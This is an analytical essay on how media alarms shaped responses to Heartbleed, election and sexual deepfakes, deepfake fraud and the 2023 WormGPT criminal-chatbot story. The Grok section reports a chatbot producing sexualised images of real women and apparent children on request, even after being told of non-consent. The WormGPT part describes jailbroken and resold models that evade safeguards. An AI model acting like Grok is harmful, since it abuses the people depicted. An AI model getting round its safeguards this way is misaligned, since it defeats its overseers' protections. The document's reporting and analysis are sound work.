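On 7 April 2014 the maintainers of OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites, announced a flaw that could expose passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. A Google engineer and a Finnish security company, Codenomicon, had found it independently. The security expert Bruce Schneier rated it an 11 on a scale of 1 to 10. Most flaws get only a catalogue number, but Codenomicon named this one Heartbleed and gave it a website and a logo of a bleeding heart. It was soon on the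 evening news.

For once, the alarm over a security flaw, Heartbleed, roughly matched the danger. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues (2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites had been vulnerable. In the network traffic they examined, they found no sign of attacks before the flaw was announced, but attacks began within a day of the announcement. The publicity had informed criminals as well as defenders. One intruder took about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. The 100 most visited websites had all repaired the flaw within two days, but only about a tenth of vulnerable sites took the less visible step of replacing security certificates that the flaw might have compromised.

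The lasting effect came when reporters went on to ask who maintained OpenSSL. A handful of people did, one of them full-time, with about $2,000 a year in donations. Within three weeks the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, had set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. A dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years. The money paid for OpenSSL developers and an audit, and also went to other neglected projects. The alarm had led to work that cost less than $5 million and protected against flaws that nobody had found yet.

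### What the alarms bought

| Alarm | Main response | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* and the 414s | Crime laws of 1984 and 1986; federal security standards and training in 1987 | Restrictions on hackers, then general defence |
| Michelangelo | Anti-virus software | General or threat-specific, depending on the product |
| Cyberporn | Ban on indecent material within minors' reach | Restrictions on publishers, struck down |
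| Year 2000 bug | Repair of date code | Threat-specific, with some general benefits |
| "Cyber Pearl Harbor" | Voluntary security framework | General defence |
| "Cyber-organised crime" | Support for wider surveillance powers | Powers justified by a group but covering everyone |
| Heartbleed | Urgent repair, then money for open-source software | Threat-specific, then general defence |

Whether an alarm led to useful action depended more on what people feared than on how accurate the coverage was. Coverage of the Michelangelo virus was badly wrong but still led people to clean their computers, while most of the certificates affected by Heartbleed stayed in place despite accurate coverage. The obvious response was a repair when the alarm was about a faulty thing, such as a date field or a neglected program, and a law when it was about a kind of person.

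The two responses also differ in how long they last. The hacking law of 1986 has not needed renewing, while defence needs new money every year, and that money tends to follow the news. Infections returned within months of March 1992, and in December 2021 a severe flaw in Log4j, another widely used program that volunteers maintained, set off the same discussion about unpaid developers as Heartbleed had.

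## Deepfakes: election fears and sexual abuse, 2017 to 2026

Deepfakes started out as pornography, but much of the later alarm was about elections. In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" posted videos in which software had put famous actresses' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. Samantha Cole reported on them for the technology site Motherboard that December, and within weeks a free program let people with little technical skill make their own. In February 2018 Reddit shut down the group that shared the videos.

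That April, BuzzFeed released a video of Barack Obama apparently insulting his successor, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele to show what forgers might do. Political forgery soon became a main theme of the coverage. Chandell Gosse and Jacquelyn Burkell, in *Politics and Porn* (2020), found that news articles described four problems: deepfakes were too easy to make and spread, they created false beliefs, they undermined politics, and they put people into sexual material without consent. Only the last was already happening on a large scale, and the articles often used it as background to the others. Karin Wahl-Jorgensen and Matt Carlson, in *Conjecturing Fearful Futures* (2021), likewise found that journalists wrote mainly about future harms.

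In September 2019, Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold detection software, reported 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice as many as the previous December. It found that 96% were pornographic, and that everyone depicted in those was a woman. The 96% figure probably overstates pornography's share somewhat, because pornographic sites label deepfakes to attract viewers, which makes them easier to find than political forgeries that are meant to pass as real. But Deeptrace had no obvious reason to exaggerate that share, since its business depended on companies and governments worrying about every kind of forgery.

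State legislators acted early against both sexual and election deepfakes. In 2019 Virginia extended its law on intimate images to deepfakes, Texas banned deceptive videos meant to influence an election in the last 30 days of a campaign, and California passed one law of each kind.

### The fear of 2024

More than two billion people voted in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years and warned that AI was making it worse. The ranking came from a survey in which nearly 1,500 experts rated the severity of 34 global risks. It therefore measured concern among people who read much the same news, and it covered all kinds of false information, most of which needs no AI.

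Within days, a robocall appeared to confirm these fears. On 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which President Biden's cloned voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, had commissioned it. The New Orleans magician who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Biden was not on the ballot but won easily on write-in votes.

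Kramer said he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI. If so, he was an availability entrepreneur who created his own example. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025, although the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, had fined him $6 million.

On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the FCC announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. The commission had been studying the question since November, and the robocall gave it a reason to hurry. The ruling added little in Kramer's case, because his call was a recording and the 1991 law already covered prerecorded voices. His fine was based on a different rule, which bans disguising the caller's number. But the ruling removed any doubt that the 1991 law covers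 calls in which software speaks live. It applies to swindlers as well as political consultants, and it places very little burden on honest callers.

### Counting the election fakes

By the summer, Taiwan, India, Britain and France had all voted without serious disruption from AI, and some of the people who had warned of it faced what The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* called an "awkward anti-climax".

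In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every entry in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the year's elections. For each entry, they judged whether its maker meant to deceive and estimated what similar material would have cost without AI.

Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. These included parodies, translated speeches and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice. The rest were four financial scams and 35 attempts at political deception. In every deceptive case, the forger could instead have hired an actor, a video editor or a voice impersonator for a few hundred dollars at most, and one of the supposed AI videos turned out to show a hired actor.

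AI added little to what people spreading election falsehoods could already do. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, which found seven times as many "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or false captions, as AI fakes in the US campaign. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that getting a lie in front of people has always been harder than making one, and that those most ready to believe it usually agree with its message already.

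Both men had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were judging their own forecast. They also relied on cases that journalists had noticed. Another list, kept by the German Marshall Fund, had 133 entries, though it began in September 2023. Even if the true number of incidents were several times the number counted, it would be small for a year of elections around the world. But the estimate of a few hundred dollars is weaker support than it looks, because it is the cost of making a single forgery. A campaign that wanted a thousand versions, each for a different audience, would save a lot of money by using AI.

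Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reached a similar result, though they had been more worried at first. In May 2024 they had urged British regulators to act before the July general election, as Horton (2024) reported in *Time running out to counter AI threats before election*. They had also cautioned against expecting AI to decide the result. According to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024), 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024 had shown examples of AI-enabled interference.

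The institute then tracked the British, French and European Parliament votes through June and July. It confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign and 11 in the other two combined. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports its conclusion that these cases had not meaningfully affected the results. It found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes in the United States, as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024). The Alan Turing Institute later told Parliament that false statements by politicians and influencers had far outnumbered AI fakes, and that people who consumed the fakes often already agreed with them.

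One of the biggest American falsehoods that autumn was that immigrants were eating pets, and another concerned the government's response to two hurricanes. PolitiFact quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI drove neither.

These counts cannot rule out that AI changed some votes. Nobody can trace a voter's decision back to a clip, so there could be "no evidence of a changed result" even if the technology were moderately harmful. But the counts do show that, contrary to predictions, forgeries did not overwhelm the campaigns.

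### Preparation, or poor detection?

People who had warned about election deepfakes could argue that their warnings worked, as programmers argued after the Year 2000 bug. Twenty technology companies signed an agreement in February 2024 to act against deceptive AI in elections. OpenAI said that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the US election. Some of those requests could have produced convincing fakes.

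The refusals are weak evidence that deepfakes were prevented, because anybody could use other image generators with fewer limits. Deepfakes did not overwhelm the elections in India or Indonesia either. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Indians used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information. They also write that in Indonesia, cartoon avatars softened the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, who won the presidency.

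*Generative Propaganda* (2025) makes a better case for deterrence. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, to limit legal and reputational risks. If that is right, consultants' fear of disgrace caused some of the effect that Kapoor and Narayanan attribute to audiences. Media coverage may have contributed to that fear, but libel and election laws much older than deepfakes must have contributed too, and nobody has separated the two influences.

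The other reply is that researchers missed most of the fakes. Platforms hold the best data on what circulates, and *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) described the Turing researchers' call for access to it. An outside count can miss operations like the one OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated stories in genuine news outlets under the names of seven invented reporters. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) also reports tests by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, in which most chatbots could not recognise AI-made pictures, sound or video, even those they had created.

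Poor detection explains some kinds of missing evidence better than others. Researchers could easily overlook invented articles, or a recording passed around in private messages. A fake video of a candidate that reached millions would be much harder to miss, because the candidate would complain. Headlines had led people to expect videos like this, and researchers probably did not miss many of them.

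### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Convincing fakes appeared just before elections in 2025. Days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a forged news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, withdrawing from the race. She denounced it at once, Meta took it down, and she won with about 63% of the vote. In New York, Andrew Cuomo's mayoral campaign posted and then deleted an AI-generated advertisement showing criminals supporting his opponent, Zohran Mamdani, who also won.

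Spending on political ads made or enhanced with AI rose sharply in the 2026 American midterm campaign. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 33 such ads, with about $20 million spent on showing them; by early September it had identified 164, with just under $80 million spent (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The total reached $187 million after the vote, compared with about $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, and Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

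The Wesleyan Media Project found ads that used AI by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having staff look for signs of AI. Michael Franz, its co-director, said in the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that they catch obvious deepfakes but "miss less obvious uses of AI", so the totals are too low. The growth since 2024 may be somewhat overstated, because more reporters were looking for AI ads in 2026 and each story could add to the count. But better searching can't explain a rise of more than three thousand times. Even so, $187 million is less than 2% of the $10.8 billion that AdImpact, whose estimates Wesleyan uses, had forecast for all political advertising in the cycle.

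"The warnings about deepfakes are coming true," Axios wrote in October, in a passage that Political Wire reprinted in *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026). This happened two years later than predicted and in a different form. The public had heard mostly about anonymous forgers and foreign governments, but the biggest users were American campaigns and political groups that paid to broadcast their deepfakes. Much of this material was too absurd to fool many people. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes an ad that showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton under the words "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater".

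Others were more lifelike. The group Citizens for Sanity ran six AI-made ads against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. In one, PolitiFact reports, he appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist". Talarico answered with an ad in which he walked among televisions showing the attacks, and another carried the label "Made by humans, not AI" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*).

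Talarico won, and Republicans did badly across the country. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology. The election results are consistent with the headline's claim that the ads didn't sway voters, but they can't prove it, because the party that bought most of the ads was facing a bad year anyway and Talarico might have won by more without them.

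Alarm over election deepfakes led to many state laws, but they had limited effect on what voters saw. By March 2026, 28 states had laws on AI in political advertising, most of which required disclosure rather than banning the ads, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. There was no federal requirement. Of the ads that Wesleyan had found by September, 69% carried no disclaimer about AI. California went further in 2024 and banned some deceptive election deepfakes, but a federal judge struck down the ban in August 2025 for violating free speech.

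Few voters were getting their election news from chatbots either. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used one for information about the 2026 election. In a separate audit, the chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly 92% to 95% accurate, and less accurate in Spanish than in English. A wrong polling date can keep someone from voting, though it is a less dramatic problem than a deepfake of a president.

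### Sexual images and the Take It Down Act

Days after the New Hampshire robocall, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, formerly Twitter. One post was viewed about 47 million times before X suspended the account behind it. Most victims are not famous. In October 2023, a classmate of 14-year-old Elliston Berry in Texas made fake nude pictures of her from ordinary photographs. Her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office stepped in.

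Rebecca Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries to estimate how common this is, and 2.2% said somebody had made, shared or threatened to share fake sexual images of them. These answers are imperfect because some victims never learn of the images and others may mistake a real picture for a fake. Still, 2.2% of adults in those countries would be several million people, whereas the election researchers were counting cases in dozens.

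The argument that AI adds little to forgery also fails for sexual deepfakes. A political campaign can easily pay a few hundred dollars for a fake made without AI, but hardly any teenager would pay that much to humiliate a classmate, and a free app removes that obstacle. The abuser does not need a mass audience, and the picture harms a girl even if her whole school knows it is fake.

Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar sponsored the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025 after the House passed it 409 to 2. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones, punishable by up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child. It also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and gave them a year to set up a process for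 doing so.

Civil liberties groups objected mainly to the removal rule, and the criminal part attracted much less opposition. The removal rule has no appeal procedure for the person who posted the material, and a platform with 48 hours to decide will be tempted to delete material before checking the complaint. Someone could therefore use a false complaint to remove lawful pictures or journalism. Trump had told Congress that he would use the bill himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

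The FCC acted on the robocall in 18 days, while Congress took more than seven years after the first deepfakes appeared to pass a law against sexual deepfakes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the FCC was interpreting an existing law and Congress had to create a new crime. Congress has passed no law against election deepfakes, and most states had banned sexual ones by 2025. Sexual deepfakes were neglected more in headlines and expert rankings than in legislation. Once reporters told the stories of Berry and other schoolgirls, legislators from both parties acted fairly quickly.

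### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that other users had posted. Grok often complied and posted the results as replies. Specialised sites and sellers on criminal forums also offered such images, but Grok was a mainstream company's product and produced them in public.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its researchers examined a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to the 4.6 million Grok had posted in that time. They could not tell how many of the people shown had consented, and the group had been in a legal fight with X. The *New York Times* separately made a cautious estimate of 1.8 million sexualised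 images of women over nine days, so there is little doubt about the scale.

Within two weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. The European Commission followed later in January. Britain also rushed to bring into force a law that Parliament had passed the year before against creating such images. X first limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers, then said it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. In early February, Reuters reporters still got Grok to produce sexualised images after telling it that the people in the photographs did not consent.

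The Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule did not bind platforms until that May, too late to help in January. But the coverage concerned a faulty product that one company could fix, and the publicity gave the company a reason to fix it quickly. The coverage was broadly right about the size of the problem, and it appeared while the abuse was happening.

### Voice and video fraud

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. He suspected a scam until he joined a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. He then sent HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers. Hong Kong police described the case in February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

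An earlier report of a cloned voice came in 2019, when the insurer Euler Hermes told the *Wall Street Journal* that a British energy firm had sent €220,000 to thieves who imitated the voice of its parent company's chief executive. The insurer believed the thieves had used AI, but nobody published a recording that outsiders could test. In 2023 McAfee, the anti-virus company whose founder had supplied the Michelangelo virus estimates, surveyed about 7,000 people and reported that one in four had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Respondents had no reliable way to tell a cloned voice from a good mimic or a bad line, so the figure reflects people's suspicions as well as actual fraud.

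The deepfake contributed to Arup's loss, since the video call overcame the victim's doubts. But the theft was a small part of an old crime. Americans alone reported $2.77 billion in losses from business email fraud to the FBI in 2024, about a hundred times what Arup lost, and in most such cases the thief needs only a plausible message. Requiring staff to call back on a known number and get a second person's approval before moving money helps protect against both fake emails and deepfake video calls, while software that looks for signs of forgery in a video call helps only with the latter.

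### When warnings make people doubt the truth

Telling people about deepfakes can itself do harm. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed versions of the Obama video to about 2,000 people in Britain. More of them were left unsure whether it was real than were deceived, and that uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media.

John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested warnings about deepfakes in two online experiments, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). They warned some participants before showing them political videos. Those participants became more likely to call any video fake, including genuine ones, but no better at picking out manipulated videos.

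An invented example shows why that does more harm than good while fakes are rare. Suppose a voter watches 1,000 political videos in a year, of which ten are fake, and a warning raises the chance that she doubts any given video from 30% to 40%. On average, she will doubt one more fake and 99 more genuine videos. If half the videos were fake, she would doubt 50 more of each. Warnings become more useful as fakes spread, so the heavy coverage of 2024 was badly timed for helping viewers spot fakes, and similar coverage in 2026 may have done less harm.

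Politicians can exploit the doubt by dismissing real evidence as AI-generated, a benefit that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was an AI fake. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic on more than 15,000 Americans in experiments published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2025. They found that a politician won back some support by calling a written report of a scandal false, but they found no such benefit when the evidence was on video, which people still trusted more than one might expect from the warnings.

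A case from Gabon suggests that doubt about whether a video is real can have serious effects in a less stable country. President Ali Bongo had been out of sight after a stroke when his office released a video of him giving a stiff New Year's address at the end of 2018. Opponents called it a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later, and their leader said the address had reinforced doubts about Bongo's fitness to rule. Forensic examiners found no sign that the video had been manipulated.

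According to DIGIT, the Turing researchers said after the 2024 elections that the hype around AI threats, as well as the threats themselves, might be eroding trust. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts have raised the same worry about the midterms.

### The wrong kind of threat

Coverage of election deepfakes exaggerated their scale in 2024 and anticipated their volume about two years too early. Its most serious error was teaching people to think of a deepfake as a lie told to the public, which leads them to ask for labels, detection software and lessons in spotting fakes. A label does nothing for a schoolgirl in a fake nude picture, who needs the picture taken down. A phone call to London would have protected Arup's money more reliably than a lesson in spotting fakes.

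Fear of election deepfakes produced the FCC's ruling and may have deterred some consultants from deceiving voters. But technology companies had limited staff for such work. *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, an Integrity Institute essay by a former platform employee, argued that AI mostly enabled old harms on platforms that had not yet fixed their known weaknesses. One such weakness was the slow removal of abusive images, and Snapchat needed no new technology to delete the pictures of Elliston Berry.

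## WormGPT and the criminal chatbots of 2023

In March 2023 a user of Hack Forums, an English-language site popular with beginner hackers, announced that he was building a chatbot for criminals called WormGPT. He put it on sale in June and closed it in August. While it was on sale, news sites in several countries presented it as the start of a new kind of cybercrime. Few people handled the story first-hand, so it is possible to work out what each had checked and had to gain.

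### From a forum to the New York Post

The seller, who called himself "Last", told other forum users that his chatbot would do "all sorts of illegal stuff". *Hype vs. Reality*, a review by Sancho and Ciancaglini that the security company Trend Micro published that August, lists his prices as €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private installation for €5,000. He told buyers that he had built a fully customised system and denied that he was reselling ChatGPT with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards. He had an obvious reason to deny it, since jailbreaks were available for free.

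News of WormGPT spread beyond the forum on 13 July, when SlashNext, a company that sold protection against fraudulent email, published a blog post by Daniel Kelley, a former criminal hacker who worked with its researchers. Kelley had obtained access to WormGPT and asked it for an email that would press an account manager into paying a fake invoice. In the post, which Security Boulevard reprinted as *WormGPT* (2023), he called the results "unsettling" and the email "remarkably persuasive". He did not compare it with an email from ChatGPT or with the templates that fraudsters already used, so the test could not show any uplift. He also did not try the email on anyone. Some readers who later saw it on a security blog thought it had all the usual signs of a scam. The post ended by offering a demonstration of SlashNext's product.

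Kelley was still more careful than many of the people who repeated him, and a reporter could have written a much less dramatic story from his post. He named the 2021 model underneath WormGPT and wrote only that the seller had "allegedly" trained it on material about malware. He described the product as similar to ChatGPT but without the limits.

The trade press took up the story within hours and sometimes added to it. In SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023), which appeared the same day, the emails were "significantly increasing the success rate" of fraud, although Kelley had measured no success rate. The article also gave 2021 as the year when somebody developed WormGPT, confusing the product with the older model it was built on. The Hacker News' *WormGPT* (2023) followed two days later, also relying on SlashNext. The tool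 was a "powerful weapon" in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Tool WormGPT Enables Convincing Fake Emails For BEC Attacks*, again on SlashNext's word. ("BEC" is business email compromise, the trade's name for fraud by emails that impersonate a colleague or supplier.)

eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat AI Tools Fuel Rise in Business Email Compromise (BEC) Attacks* went further and blamed ChatGPT and similar tools for a "dramatic rise" in this kind of fraud. The FBI's figures show nothing of the sort. Americans reported 21,832 cases in 2022 and 21,489 in 2023, while their losses went up from about $2.7 billion to $2.9 billion. Many victims never report the crime, so these figures are incomplete. But in July 2023 nobody yet had figures for that year, and the site stated the rise as a fact. Its page also carries a notice that it may earn money when readers click on links to its partners.

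Consumer sites then picked up the story. PC Gamer's headline, which began *'ChatGPT's evil twin' WormGPT is devoid of morals*, also gave the price, €60 a month, and said the chatbot was on the dark web. The article quoted Adrianus Warmenhoven, an adviser to the privacy-software company NordVPN, who thought criminals now wanted to "drive this technology forward". WormGPT was poor evidence for that because its base model was two years old.

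A second product, FraudGPT, appeared while this coverage was running. LevelBlue, a security company, dates the first FraudGPT advertisements to 22 July, nine days after SlashNext's post. On 25 July Netenrich, which sells software for running security teams, published a blog post about it by its researcher Rakesh Krishnan. He worked from the seller's promotional material, which claimed more than 3,000 sales, and later coverage repeated that number. In August SlashNext warned that it believed WormGPT's creator was already building more advanced versions with internet access and image recognition, according to Security Boulevard's *After WormGPT and FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBART are on the Horizon* (2023).

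On 9 August, the New York Post published *Outlaw AI chatbots are making cybercrime easier and more frequent* (2023), which said that readers could get such chatbots for a modest subscription and named DarkBERT, WormGPT and FraudGPT as ones SlashNext had noticed. By then sales of WormGPT had stopped, and the seller of the other two had apparently withdrawn them six days earlier. DarkBERT was also the name of a legitimate research model, which a South Korean security company had trained on text from the dark web to help classify criminal pages. The seller on the messaging service Telegram had probably just borrowed the name.

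| Date in 2023 | Who passed the story on | What they relied on | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to July | "Last", the seller | His own knowledge of the product | Sales |
| 13 July | SlashNext | An email written by WormGPT, and forum posts | Customers for email protection |
| From 13 July | SiliconANGLE, The Hacker News and other trade sites | SlashNext | Readers and advertising |
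| 25 July | Netenrich | The FraudGPT seller's promotional material | Customers for security software |
| 8 August | Krebs on Security (2023), a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs | The WormGPT seller's old posts and an interview with him | Readers and a scoop |
| 9 August | New York Post | SlashNext | Readers |

The number of articles is therefore a very poor measure of the strength of the evidence. Most coverage of WormGPT relied on Kelley's post, and the coverage of FraudGPT relied on an advertisement. This is the kind of informational cascade that Kuran and Sunstein described. Everyone who relayed the claims also had a reason to repeat the alarming parts and leave out the dull ones, such as the age of the model.

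### What the seller was selling

Krebs was one of the few to interview WormGPT's maker. He traced the seller's old usernames to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who said that other coders were doing most of the work. About 200 customers had paid, which would have brought in €20,000 if each had bought one month at €100.

The programmer told Krebs that WormGPT had run since its launch on GPT-J 6B, a model that EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, had released as a free download in 2021. GPT-J has six billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in 2020. EleutherAI had never trained GPT-J to refuse harmful requests, so the lack of ethical limits that made WormGPT seem sinister was already present in the free model. The programmer claimed to have added a large collection of training data, but he didn't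 say what was in it. He also told Krebs that anyone who tested WormGPT would see "no difference" from other uncensored models or from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

By late July the developers were complaining on their Telegram channel that the media had misrepresented them from the beginning. They said they were "uncensored, not blackhat" ("blackhat" means criminal) and blamed the misunderstanding on a joke in the channel's name. They also began blocking some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime. Their complaint is hard to accept, because in the same weeks the seller was telling members of another criminal forum that WormGPT's malicious programs would get past most anti-virus software.

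The seller ended the project on 8 August, the day Krebs published. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of criminal forums, quotes his closing statement, in which he said his product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". He added that anyone could get the same results or better with a well-known jailbreak or by using GPT-J directly, and asked why the media did not report this.

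Hughes and colleagues do not name the product, because they disguise the people and tools in their data and reword what forum users wrote, but reporting from 2023 identifies it as WormGPT. The advertisement they reproduce matches the one Krebs quoted nearly word for word. Sophos' November 2023 review, *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, contains the same sentence from the closing statement, with WormGPT's name in it. *Inside the Rise of ‘Dark’ AI Tools* (Schwartz, 2023) had already quoted part of that sentence on 17 August. Hughes and colleagues date the statement to the second quarter of 2024, which must be either a mistake or the date of a later copy.

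The seller had reason to play the product down, since his name had just been published in connection with a crime tool. That publicity is also a likelier reason for closing than being upset about the coverage. But the technical part of his statement doesn't depend on his honesty, because GPT-J was free and jailbreaks for ChatGPT were circulating on ordinary social media. Sancho and Ciancaglini accepted that WormGPT was probably a real custom model, the only one they found on Hack Forums, while some buyers told other forum users that it had been a scam. Either way the uplift was small, since a criminal who paid €100 got at most a convenient version of something available for free.

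### Coverage as free advertising

Criminals who buy from other criminals expect to be cheated and can't complain to the police, so a new seller needs someone credible to vouch for the product. A security company is especially credible because it is supposed to be working against the seller. When SlashNext called WormGPT's email remarkably persuasive, it gave the seller a better endorsement than he could have bought, and PC Gamer then included the price in its headline.

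The timing of the copycats fits this account. The Telegram channel that sold FraudGPT first advertised unnamed AI services. Sancho and Ciancaglini saw the names appear on 27 July, when the channel was offering FraudGPT, DarkBARD and DarkBERT. WolfGPT, advertised as better than WormGPT, appeared on 28 July. XXXGPT followed on 29 July, and Evil-GPT was offered on 9 August as a $10 alternative to WormGPT. Sellers would probably not have compared their products to WormGPT unless buyers had heard of it.

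Interest on the forums also grew. By August, Hack Forums had a section called "Dark AI", and Cybersixgill's *New ‘wormgpt’ crimeware generates malicious code and phishing lures* (2023) described advertisements on a Russian forum and "extensive chatter" on an English-language one. But much of the interest was casual. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to such tools and never more than 25 discussions of WormGPT at a time.

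None of this proves that the press caused the copycats. ChatGPT had made chatbots fashionable, and WormGPT had attracted plenty of interest on Hack Forums before SlashNext wrote about it. Krebs did not report how many of the 200 customers came after 13 July. Publicity also drove some criminals away. One user of XSS, a Russian-language forum, thought a project with this much press attention was best avoided. The more careful criminals probably reasoned the same way, so the publicity would have attracted mainly beginners.

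At the end of 2025, years after the original WormGPT shut down, Ciancaglini and Sancho reported in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that several Telegram channels and chatbots were still using its name, almost certainly with no connection to the original. One group was seeking investors and claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 of them, a figure the researchers doubted. They attributed the copying to WormGPT's notoriety, much of which came from newspaper coverage.

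If the copies did not work, their main victims were the would-be criminals who bought them. The coverage may then have done some good by steering beginners towards useless products. But a teenager who comes to a forum looking for a criminal chatbot may stay and meet people who sell tools that work.

### What Trend Micro and Sophos found

Within months, two larger security companies examined the whole market and were much less alarmed. Sancho and Ciancaglini opened their review by asking whether generative AI was disrupting the criminal world as it was the software industry, and answered "No." They searched forums and Telegram channels for evidence that WormGPT's rivals worked and found only promotional material and demonstration videos.

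They also questioned whether the rivals were plausible. WormGPT had taken a team months to develop, yet the seller of its rivals claimed to have four separate models ready at once, each of which would have needed its own training and computing power. He was far more likely to be passing customers' questions to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts, with a jailbreak added. Evil-GPT was easier to assess because a buyer reported that it would not run without a key to OpenAI's own service.

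This reasoning was indirect, but researchers who gained access to such services found much the same thing. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 investigation in which Lin and colleagues found that 212 services selling jailbroken models all ran on eight underlying systems.

Sophos read four criminal forums in the autumn of 2023 and counted eight similar products besides WormGPT and FraudGPT. Forum users were often rude about them. One person who tried XXXGPT's demo found that it still refused his requests, and others accused the sellers of fraud. On two of the forums, Sophos found fewer than 100 posts about AI, against almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. Its researchers said this was "counter to our expectations". Criminals did use ChatGPT, but mostly for routine tasks such as converting code between programming languages.

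Both companies are vendors, so the question of motive applies to them too. A company that corrects a rival's scare gains a reputation for good sense, which helps it sell. But neither had a product that depended on criminal chatbots being harmless, and frightened customers generally buy more, so scepticism earned them less than another warning would have. The bigger weakness in their evidence is that they mostly saw what criminals chose to post. A gang using an AI tool successfully would have no reason to write about it on a forum that security companies read.

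Sophos's later reviews are useful because the same researchers returned to the same forums. About a year after the first review, Sophos's *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* counted only three new criminal chatbots, one of which had a broken link. A few criminals had added AI to their spamming software, but the researchers found no sign of anyone using AI to create new malware. By 2026, AI had become a prominent subject on the forums. Sophos's *AI in the underground* describes sellers who advertise old tools as "AI-enabled" and notes that many of the claims remain untested.

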